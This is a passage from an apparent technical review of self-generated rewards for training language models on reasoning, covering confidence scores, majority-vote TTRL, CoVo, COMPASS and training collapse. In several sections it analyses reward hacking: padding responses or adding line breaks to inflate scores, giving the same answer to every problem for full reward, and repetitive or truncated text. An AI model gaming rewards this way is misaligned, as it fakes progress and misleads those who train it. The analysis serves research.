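Two 100-token solutions with 14 uncertain tokens each can have the same average entropy but different centroids. If the uncertain phases cover tokens 11–20 and 41–44 in the first solution, its centroid is 0.23. If they cover tokens 11–14 and 81–90 in the second, its centroid is 0.65, and the first solution scores better on this measure.

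The experiments sampled 32 or 64 responses per task, discarded those with unusual centroids, and picked the response with the lowest centroid from the rest. Across five models and six sets of tasks, this beat the average single response by 5.3 points. Picking the response with the highest self-certainty gained only 0.2 points on average, doing better than a single response in 15 of the 30 cases and worse in the rest. On the 2025 AIME problems, the open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 76.5 percent with a single response, 70.0 percent with the most self-certain response and 90.0 percent with the lowest-centroid response. There are only 30 problems in that set, so the last two scores differ by six problems.

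Zhao, Zhu and colleagues used the centroid only for selection and mentioned training as a possible later use. In training, it would still be a whole-response reward, because every token would receive the same score even though the position of the doubt affects that score. It might also be easy to exploit. If the second solution above continued for another 100 confident tokens, its centroid would fall from 0.65 to 0.32 with no change to the reasoning. Appending a solved problem, the trick that defeated the frozen scorer, would lower the centroid in the same way.

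### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward carries no information, so without a control, the results for Intuitor and RENT don't show that confidence distinguishes right reasoning from wrong.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with true ones, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards. Most of the gain was absent on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math models have also improved when rewarded for format alone and when rewarded for incorrect answers.

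If rewards are assigned by coin toss, independently of the responses, plain REINFORCE updates cancel out on average. The clipping in GRPO can upset this balance. Suppose clipping takes effect when a token's probability has changed by 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 at most, an increase of 11 percent, so clipping never limits its rise, but it does stop the probability from falling below 0.72. Random rewards can therefore leave a net push towards tokens that were already likely.

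Shao and colleagues argue that this happened, and that the preference it strengthened was Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in code. *Checking the Checkers* presents two rival explanations. One is contamination, meaning the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8 percent. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* develops this explanation, hypothesizing that misleading rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

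The other rival explanation is that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards, and that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. The paper also argues that its training problems are uncontaminated, but the models could still have memorised the test problems.

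A later experiment suggests that contamination is not enough as a general explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) trained models on sequences of random tokens instead of real problems and assigned rewards by coin toss. When the tokens came with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and show the reasoning, an OLMo-2 checkpoint improved from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent on held-out problems. The outcome was very different with the random tokens alone. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction was apparently enough to elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

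A large gain on a base model, even one from outside the Qwen family, does not show that the reward carried information. This also applies to confidence rewards, which change the policy's entropy by design.

### Learning the format

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues looked for a more ordinary cause of the early gains. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with confidence rewards, using almost the same set-up as Intuitor. They then sorted the trained model's responses to about 500 test problems by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format.

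| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | Wrong answer, right format | Wrong answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 | 261 |

A test that requires the right format would show an improvement of 28 problems after 20 updates. Over the same period, the number of right answers in any format fell by two. The model had hardly become better at mathematics, but it had nearly stopped losing credit for answers it already got right. By update 40, it had lost most of that gain because it was making more errors. (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, but the separate counts add up to 261, and 235 is the number of wrong answers.)

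They attribute the change in format to shorter, more direct responses. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" often appear where entropy is high, and training made them rarer. At first this helps the model reach an answer before it hits the output limit, but later it removes the rechecking that would have caught mistakes.

If that is right, a model that already follows instructions should gain little, and they found this. They also blended the weights of a base model and its chat-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each blend with self-certainty. Blends with up to 15 percent of the chat-tuned weights improved clearly, but the blend with 20 percent and the fully chat-tuned model hardly improved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the lower initial entropy of the last two. But blending in chat-tuned weights also teaches the model the format, so the experiment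 can't separate the effect of low entropy from that of already knowing the format.

### Gains beyond format and chance

The best reply comes from RENT, because Prabhudesai and colleagues ran both necessary controls on a chat-tuned model: one rewarded only the correct format, and the other assigned rewards at random. The table gives percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

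| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

The random and format rewards gave almost identical results on every test, which fits the idea that random updates mostly help a model express what it already knows. Both confidence rewards did better on average, self-certainty by 2.7 points and RENT's entropy reward by 4.9. So about half of self-certainty's gain, and about a third of RENT's, can be achieved without information about the quality of the reasoning. A plausible explanation for the rest is that the model's confidence is a useful signal of that quality.

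The main weakness is that the model trained on the test problems. Across all six models, RENT beat the format reward in 22 of 24 comparisons on those tests, but in only three of six on GSM8K, which has separate training problems. Several models already scored above 85 percent on GSM8K, which left little room to improve. Mistral-7B started at 38.1 percent and reached 39.3 with the format reward and 49.2 with RENT. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a confidence reward can teach more than format, and that what it teaches carries over to new problems. However, Prabhudesai and colleagues give random-reward results only for the Qwen model, not for Mistral-7B.

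Zhao, Kang and colleagues also ran a random-reward control. It severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B under the settings in which self-certainty helped, so random updates can't account for that model's gain. To address concerns about contamination, they also trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose training data is public. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 30.2 to 37.2 percent with self-certainty and to 37.4 percent with true answers. Since random rewards can also improve an OLMo-2 model, a random-reward run from the same starting point would make this result more convincing.

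Their other evidence is that correct responses to MATH500 had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, and that this separation was clearest after training with Intuitor. But the test pools responses to different problems. A model is likely to be both confident and correct on easy problems, and neither on hard ones, so the scores could separate well even if they couldn't identify the better of two solutions to the same problem. GRPO only compares solutions to the same problem. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of comparison in their selection experiments, where self-certainty was hardly better than a random choice. However, they used heavily trained reasoning models, and training may have distorted those models' confidence. The base models used for Intuitor may have had more informative scores.

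In tests with a range of training settings, He and colleagues found self-certainty unusually stable compared with the other confidence rewards, but its gains were small. In an appendix, they conclude that rewards from a model's own outputs can improve its ability, based on tests of TTRL, which rewards agreement with the most frequent answer instead of confidence. If such training only made a model more consistent, a single response from the trained model should be no more accurate than a majority vote among the original model's responses. They compared the two on the problems used for training. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a majority vote among 1,024 responses from the original model scored 37.3 percent, while single responses from the trained model averaged 48.9 percent. For the 7B version, the figures were 50.8 and 68.1 percent.

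According to the text, the problems came from AIME 2024, which seems doubtful. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured only 14.3 percent on AIME 2024 for the chat-tuned 7B model, whereas the appendix reports 33.2 percent for two-response votes by the untuned model. Whatever the benchmark, the result shows that training on self-generated rewards can change a model's most common answer, often for the better. He and colleagues also conclude that the trained model can solve a broader range of problems. A majority vote can't establish that, because the original model may already have produced the right answer in a minority of its 1,024 attempts.

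## Agreement across samples as a reward for reasoning paths

Unlike a confidence score, which can be computed from a single response, agreement requires sampling the same problem many times to see how often the policy reaches each answer. The method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) samples several reasoning paths for one problem and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. It needs no training, and it improved accuracy on all four language models in the paper's experiments.

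The vote helps because a single response is only one sample from the policy. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer to the shirt problem, 32.40, 60 percent of the time and 16.20 otherwise. The correct answer then wins an outright majority of 64 responses about 93 percent of the time. If the policy instead misreads the problem 60 percent of the time, 16.20 wins just as often. More samples make the vote more likely to match the policy's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

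### Training on the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the majority vote into a training reward. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a policy on a benchmark's own test problems, without their answers. The policy writes 64 responses to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of the responses, rewarding those that match the label, and the updated policy writes the responses for the next round of voting.

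The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from the votes as from the true answers to the same problems.

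Some of these gains have little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9 percent of the easiest problems and 36.3 percent of those in the middle level, whereas a model limited by its mathematical ability should do better on the easiest ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. Training cut them to 624 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.2 percent. Much of what the model learned was probably to stop and state its answer. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B is a better test because it had already been through extensive reasoning training. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 51.7 to 69.2 percent, but that is only about five more of the 30 problems it trained on.

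The trained models also became more accurate than the majority votes that supplied their first training labels. On AMC, single responses from the trained 1.5B model were over 20 points more accurate than a majority vote of 16 responses from the original model. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the labels improving along with the policy. If the policy were trained on each problem in isolation, it would usually settle on the answer it originally gave most often, so most of the extra gain must come from what it learns on other problems, including how to format and finish a response.

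### A vote of five to three

Suppose the policy samples eight solutions to the shirt problem. Five take off 25 dollars and end at 16.20, while three end at 32.40. The pseudo-label is then 16.20, and GRPO gives each faulty solution an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one −1.29. The update therefore makes the faulty discount step more probable and the correct one less probable.

A faulty step can also be rewarded when the majority is right. Suppose the vote is five to three for 32.40, and one of the five reasoning paths behind that answer gives 25 percent of 40 as 15 and then 40 − 15 as 30. The two errors cancel out, so both steps get an advantage of +0.77.

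EMPO, another method from 2025, groups answers by meaning and bases the reward on each group's probability. If each of the eight solutions were rewarded by the share of responses that agree with it, the rewards would be 0.625 and 0.375 instead of 1 and 0. With only two distinct answers, GRPO's normalisation turns these into the same advantages as a majority vote would give. The softer reward changes the advantages only when there are three or more distinct answers.

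Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong label does less harm than it seems to. On AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was initially right for only 37 percent of problems, yet 92 percent of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The wrong answers were so scattered that most also differed from the wrong label and so correctly received a reward of 0, which they call a "Lucky Hit".

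The 92 percent is only limited reassurance, because rewards can be accurate for most responses to a problem and still reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose 10 of 64 responses share a wrong answer, 4 are right, and 50 give other, scattered wrong answers. The 50 zeros are correct, so reward accuracy is 78 percent. But only the 10 responses that share the wrong answer have a positive advantage, at +2.32 each. The 4 correct responses get −0.43, the same as the 50 scattered errors. The scatter limits the damage, because a wrong answer that appears in few responses gets less total reinforcement than one that dominates.

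*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round. Other variants try to make the label more reliable without outside help. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses the model's token confidence during reasoning. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a vote discards every minority response, however good its reasoning. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the vote's reliability varies between prompts, partly because the number of samples is limited.

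### Measuring where a solution is heading

The CoVo method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) stops a solution at each intermediate point and measures how probable the model finds each of the final answers it sampled. It rates a solution as more trustworthy if the model favours that solution's answer from early on than if it does so only late.

Let $s_i$ be the problem plus the first $i$ steps of a solution, so that $s_0$ is the bare problem. The *distance* from this state to an answer $a$ with $n$ tokens is

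$$d(s_i,a)=-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_i)}{n},$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model writes the whole answer immediately after that state. Dividing by $n$ keeps a long answer from seeming distant just because it has more tokens. If a solution has $T$ states and the policy's samples contain $K$ different answers, the distances form a $T\times K$ matrix $D$, with the solution's own answer in column 0.

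Two numbers summarise the matrix. *Consistency* is the share of states at which the solution's own answer is the nearest. *Volatility* is the position of the last state at which it is not, divided by $T$:

$$\text{Con}=\frac1T\,\#\{i: D_{i,0}=\min_k D_{i,k}\},\qquad \text{Vol}=\frac1T\max\{i: D_{i,0}\neq\min_k D_{i,k}\}.$$

The table below uses invented distances for two four-step solutions of the shirt problem, both ending at 32.40. Trace A applies the discount correctly from the start. Trace B first subtracts 25 dollars, then corrects this to 25 percent and recomputes. The other sampled answer is 16.20.

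| State | A: distance to 32.40 | A: distance to 16.20 | B: distance to 32.40 | B: distance to 16.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, bare problem | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| $s_1$, after one step | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| $s_2$, after two steps | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| $s_3$, after three steps | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Trace A favours its own answer at three of the four states, all except state 0, so its consistency is 0.75 and its volatility is 0. Trace B favours its own answer only at the last state, so its consistency is 0.25 and its volatility is 2/4, or 0.5.

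Measuring distances is faster than having the model write judgements, because the model only has to read existing text. Zhang and colleagues report that it takes 4.5 seconds for 16,000 tokens on an A100 processor, about the time the same model needs to write 390 tokens.

They also checked whether the two numbers differ between correct and incorrect responses. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. On MATH-500, volatility averaged 0.27 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones. (One spread in the same table, 0.785 for incorrect responses on GPQA, can't be right, because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5.) These differences are large, but the averages pool responses to different problems, as the evidence for self-certainty does, so they may partly reflect how hard each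 problem is.

### Combining the two numbers

CoVo groups solutions by final answer and gives every solution in a group of size $G$ the same intrinsic reward. The simpler of two versions is the group's average of consistency minus volatility. For A and B, that is (0.75 − 0.25)/2, or 0.25. The main version treats each solution as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility, and takes the length of the average arrow:

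$$r_{\text{int}}=\frac1G\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}\text{Con}_i\,\big(\cos\text{Vol}_i,\ \sin\text{Vol}_i\big)\Big\|.$$

For A and B, this is 0.488. Their average consistency is 0.5, so volatility has lowered the reward by only 0.012.

The effect is small because of the formula itself. An arrow's length doesn't depend on its direction, so a solution that is alone in its group gets a reward equal to its consistency, whatever its volatility. If all the solutions in a group have the same volatility, the reward is their average consistency, even if they all settle late. Volatility lowers the reward only when the arrows point in different directions, and since all the angles lie between 0 and 1 radian, it can lower the reward by at most about 12 percent of the group's average consistency.

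In Appendix B, Zhang and colleagues set out to prove that higher volatility always lowers this reward, as it does in the simpler version. When the volatility of solution $i$ rises by $\Delta$, the reward changes in proportion to

$$-\sum_{j\neq i}\text{Con}_i\,\text{Con}_j\,\sin\!\big(\text{Vol}_i-\text{Vol}_j+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big)\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\big).$$

For a lone solution, the sum is empty and nothing changes. For larger groups, the proof assumes that the rise moves the solution away from the others, so that the first sine is positive. If the rise moves it closer, the sign flips. Suppose trace A kept its consistency of 0.75, but the state at which it favours 16.20 moved from $s_0$ to $s_2$. Its volatility would rise from 0 to 0.5, the same as B's, and the group's reward would rise from 0.488 to 0.5. Under the simpler version, the reward would fall from 0.25 to 0.

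(The paper's pseudocode doesn't match its definition of volatility. It records the last state at which the solution's own answer *is* the nearest, which would give both A and B a volatility of 0.75.)

The second part of the reward is a curiosity term, meant to keep the samples varied enough to compare. For a step with tokens $u_1,\dots,u_m$, it is

$$r_{\text{cur}}=-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\pi_\theta(u_j\mid\text{text before }u_j)\;-\;\ln\!\big(1+D_{\text{KL}}(P,U)\big),$$

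where $P$ is the model's token distribution for that step and $U$ is the uniform distribution. The first part rewards steps that the model found improbable. The second part subtracts more when the distribution is far from uniform, so it penalises roughly what Intuitor's self-certainty rewards. The pseudocode averages the term over a solution's steps and, as printed, reverses the sign of the first part.

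CoVo therefore uses the steps to calculate a path's reward but doesn't reward each step separately. A and B get the same intrinsic reward of 0.488, although A never made the error. Within B, the step that took off 25 dollars gets the same intrinsic reward as the step that corrected it. The curiosity term can differ between A and B, but only because of how surprising their text was.

### Early commitment and self-correction

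Suppose a third solution, C, misreads the discount throughout and ends at 16.20. If C leans towards 16.20 at every state, its consistency is 1. As the only solution with that answer, it earns a reward of 1, about twice what the two correct solutions get.

One reason is that every solution starts from the bare problem, so the answer the model would guess before doing any work automatically gains some consistency. In this example that answer is 16.20. Removing that advantage doesn't fully solve the problem. If the model favoured 32.40 from the bare problem instead, A would have a consistency of 1, B of 0.5 and C of 0.75. The correct pair, A and B, would then earn 0.73, which is still less than C's 0.75. A alone would have earned 1, so the correct answer would lose its lead because of B, the solution that caught its own mistake.

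This is a real weakness for a method meant to improve reasoning, because rechecking is useful when the model was heading for the wrong answer. The signal can still help when errors come late. Suppose that, in the vote of five to three, the five faulty solutions made different late slips that happened to give the same answer, and their consistency averaged 0.4, while the three correct ones averaged 0.75. CoVo would then favour the correct answer even though it lost the vote, because the reward doesn't depend on the group's size. But a misreading of the problem comes early, so the model's leanings repeat the error instead of exposing it.

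Consistency also depends on where a solution puts its line breaks, because Zhang and colleagues separate steps using simple rules such as newlines. Four more lines restating B's result would give it eight states, raising its consistency from 0.25 to 0.625 and lowering its volatility from 0.5 to 0.25 without improving the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues criticise majority voting because a policy could earn full reward by answering "0" to every problem. CoVo's intrinsic reward doesn't rule this out either. When every sample gives the same answer, that answer is the nearest at every state, and consistency is 1. Zhang and colleagues set aside prompts where all the samples agree, because identical answers usually provide no useful training signal. That leaves the curiosity term to keep the policy from giving the same answer in every sample.

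The paper's theory doesn't show that the reward favours correct answers. One result relates the reward to a lower bound on the probability of an answer, but the bound holds for wrong answers too. Another result bounds how quickly training raises the true reward, but it assumes that CoVo already ranks a good answer highest.

### CoVo against voting and checked answers

Three chat-tuned models trained on problems, mostly mathematical, without answers, using 16 samples per problem. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, then the average over seven benchmarks: four in mathematics, two in general knowledge and common sense, and one in science.

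| Training | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0, 41.8 | 63.6, 51.8 | 76.4, 62.1 |
| GRPO, true answers | 51.8, 45.3 | 67.4, 54.4 | 78.2, 63.7 |
| EMPO | 51.2, 45.3 | 67.4, 54.0 | 78.0, 63.4 |
| TTRL | 51.0, 45.3 | 67.8, 54.4 | 78.2, 63.5 |
| CoVo | 51.2, 45.6 | 68.2, 55.0 | 78.4, 64.0 |

CoVo has the best average for all three models, but it beats TTRL by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. For the two Qwen models, over half of that lead comes from one extra problem solved on AMC, which has only 40. Without AMC, the lead is 0.2 to 0.4 points. On MATH-500, CoVo solves only one or two more problems out of 500 than TTRL. The experiments show that CoVo can match training on true answers in this setting, but they give little evidence that using the intermediate reasoning works better than counting the final answers.

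All the methods, including the one with true answers, end up within about a point of each other, so the setting may leave little room for any reward to outperform the others. TTRL raised the chat-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.8 points on MATH-500 here, from a starting score of 76.4. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise the base version of the same model by 20 points, from 60.5 to 80.5. The final scores are similar, and the main difference is the starting score. Zuo and colleagues also trained on the test problems.

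CoVo has a clearer advantage in the variety of solutions. On MATH, the word overlap among Qwen2.5-3B's solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.69 before training to 0.79 after CoVo, 0.92 after GRPO with true answers and 0.93 after TTRL. In the paper's training curves, CoVo's rewards also matched the true answers more steadily than those of TTRL and EMPO. This matters because rewards based on the vote can collapse in longer runs.

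The ablations vary the reward and keep the rest of the method. The figures are averages over the same seven benchmarks.

| Reward | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow version and curiosity | 45.6 | 55.0 |
| Consistency minus volatility, and curiosity | 45.4 | 54.1 |
| Arrow version alone | 45.2 | 53.9 |
| Consistency minus volatility alone | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Curiosity alone | 36.1 | 47.1 |

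Training on curiosity alone made both models worse than before training, as expected from a reward for improbable text. Adding it to either intrinsic reward improved scores by 0.4 to 1.2 points. Without curiosity, the arrow version beat the simpler one by about a point on both models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its resistance to outliers. Another possible explanation is that volatility barely affects it, whereas the simpler version subtracts volatility in full. Training on consistency alone would distinguish between the two explanations, but the ablations don't include it.

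### Adding path scores to the vote

*Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination* (Tang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) presents COMPASS, a method that keeps the vote from TTRL and adds two confidence measures. Both measures start from the gap between the probabilities of the model's most likely and second most likely tokens. When the model is split between two tokens, such as "percent" and "dollars", the gap is almost zero, although self-certainty can be very high.

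The first measure gives each response a voting weight of $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gap over the response, so steadier responses count for more. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer and a wrong answer have three votes each, and the weights break the tie by 2.455 to 2.414. The weights can do little more than break ties, because the gap lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5 and every weight lies between 0.61 and 1. One response can therefore outweigh another by a factor of at most 1.65, which is too little to overturn a vote of five to three, where the minority would need a factor of 1.67.

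COMPASS then multiplies the reward for matching the winning answer by a credibility score. The score is the highest weight among the responses that gave the winning answer, divided by the highest weight among all responses. In the same example, the score is 0.824/0.840, so the most confident response, which was wrong, lowers the reward by 2 percent.

The second measure scores the path. If $g_t$ is the gap at token $t$ and $H_t$ is the entropy there, the path reward is

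$$R_{\text{path}}=\sum_t w_t\,g_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{H_t}}{\sum_k e^{H_k}}.$$

A token with an entropy of 2 counts about seven times as much as one with an entropy near 0, so the reward mostly reflects how decisive the model was where it had many options. The formula adds the token values into one number, which is combined with the answer reward to give a single score for the response. This makes it a whole-response reward in the terms used here, although Tang and colleagues call it dense feedback for each token. It rewards decisiveness rather than correctness, so a solution where the model writes "dollars" without hesitation can score higher than one where it hesitates and then writes "percent".

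COMPASS beat TTRL in 11 of 12 comparisons across three models and four benchmarks, mostly by small margins. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, COMPASS scored 18.3 percent on AIME 2024 and TTRL 15.8, while on MATH-500 they scored 73.1 and 72.4. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on AIME, where COMPASS scored 3.5 percent and TTRL 6.7. Tang and colleagues suggest that this model lacks the knowledge to solve these problems, so its uncertain tokens reflect confusion rather than a real choice between methods, and rewarding decisiveness at those tokens reinforces guesses.

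In the ablation on AIME with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the weighted vote contributed more than either the path reward or the credibility score. This is surprising because the weights have such a narrow range, but answers to AIME problems are often scattered. When the leading answers have only a few votes each, ties and near-ties are common, and even a small difference in weight can decide the label.

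## Why training on self-generated rewards rises and then collapses

Rewarding the majority answer works well in short runs, but in long ones accuracy can rise and then collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They used the same kind of reward as TTRL, with 32 solutions per problem, and tested the model on three sets of competition problems outside the training data. After training on MATH or on old AIME problems, the model did about as well as when rewarded for matching the true answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while the run with true answers kept improving slowly.

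When accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the original model. After 1,200 updates, the model gave the answer 1 to every problem, along with incoherent text. This earns full reward because the solutions always agree. Training on MATH also collapsed, but only after more than two passes through the data.

A model that collapses in this way can still reason correctly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples of responses that earned full reward in its majority-vote run on science problems, after 846 updates to Qwen2.5-3B. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel but again answered 0.

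### How a vote sharpens the policy

He and colleagues, who also ran the Countdown experiment, explain part of this mathematically. For a single problem, let $p$ be the *majority share*, the probability that a solution from the policy ends at the answer that won the vote and so earns a reward of 1. Suppose each round of training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy at the start of the round. The best policy for that round multiplies the probability of every majority solution by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new majority share is

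$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}.$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.72 when $\beta=1$. Suppose the policy solves the shirt problem with the starting probabilities below, and training reaches the optimum in every round.

| Round | Ends at 16.20 (majority) | Ends at 32.40 (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
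| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the correct answer, 32.40, had started at 0.40 instead, the same three rounds would have raised accuracy from 40 to 93 percent, because the formula does not depend on which answer is correct.

Rewarding the majority answer also doesn't improve the reasoning steps, because solutions that reach that answer keep their original proportions to one another. If one in five of the solutions ending at 32.40 got there through two errors that cancel out, that fraction stays the same after any number of training rounds.

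The general idea predates the work of He et al. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines *sharpening* as any process that tilts a base model towards responses with a higher self-reward. This improves the model only if those responses are also better. Zhang et al. had also argued in the CoVo paper that majority voting drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. He et al. add a convergence theorem that gives a rate.

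### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is that the majority share converges to 1 if the same answer wins the vote in every round and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The paper's main text includes only a weaker condition, that the share rises with every update, which would allow it to level off at 0.6. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition. If every update reaches the optimum and $\beta=1$, the distance left to 1 eventually shrinks to 37 percent of its previous value each round. If each update covers only a tenth of the way, it shrinks to about 94 percent.

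The derivation also measures drift from the previous round's policy, so the penalty never builds up. GRPO usually measures it from a fixed model, which would stop the share in the example at 0.64 if $\beta=1$. The difference hardly matters in practice, because penalties are much weaker. With *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, the odds could grow by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, before the penalty stopped them. He et al. used no penalty in their default runs, and adding one with $\beta=0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 updates.

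To check the assumptions, the researchers trained the model on four MATH problems, one at a time, with 1,024 solutions per update. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7 and 15 percent to over 98 percent after 50 updates. These conditions are close to ideal for the theorem. The ordinary runs used only eight solutions per problem, so the majority answer, which serves as the label, can change from one round to the next. For example, if a policy splits 60 to 40 between two answers, the more probable one wins an eight-sample vote only about 71 percent of the time, with ties broken at random.

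The evidence for other rewards is weaker. He and colleagues claim that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the initial distribution, but their proof sketch for confidence rewards requires a more probable response always to earn a higher reward. That holds when the reward is the response's probability. It can fail for average log-probability, which may give a long response a higher reward than a shorter, more probable one, and for token-level entropy, which does not depend on which token the policy sampled. He and colleagues exclude self-certainty from the proof. For these three rewards, the claim depends on the experiments.

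### The rise and the fall

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, with 64 problems per update. Early in training, using the majority-vote reward matched or beat using true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Later, the reward kept rising while test accuracy and reward accuracy, the measure from the Countdown runs, both fell.

He and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the drift penalty and the number of solutions per problem. These settings greatly affected when the model collapsed. When each batch was split into 64 separate updates, it collapsed within 20 steps, because later updates relied on votes from a policy that had already changed. With 32 solutions per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for a full pass through the data. More votes make the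 label more reliable, but He and colleagues argue that they also push the model towards it more strongly.

Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He et al. conclude that tuning changes when a model collapses but not whether it does. The evidence supports this conclusion for majority voting on a large dataset. It is less clear for self-certainty, the most stable of the confidence rewards, because showing that it also collapses would require longer runs.

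### Different rewards fail differently

With separately tuned settings for each reward, the five rewards in the comparison failed in three ways.

| Reward | What happened to the model |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Repetitive text |
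| Token-level entropy | Repetitive text |

The answers are short because the reward is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response gets a reward of 0.35 and a 40-token response gets 0.015. The policy can therefore raise its reward by leaving out reasoning steps.

Averaging removes that incentive but creates an incentive to repeat tokens. The 40-token response has an average log-probability of −0.105. If the policy adds 40 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, the average rises to −0.053. Repeated tokens are highly predictable, so they also lower the average entropy.

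Majority voting avoids both problems because it depends only on the answer, not the wording. The policy can still exploit it, but only by making its answers agree. He et al. suggest that self-certainty declines slowly because comparing each distribution with a uniform one is less aggressive than maximising probability directly.

### One problem at a time

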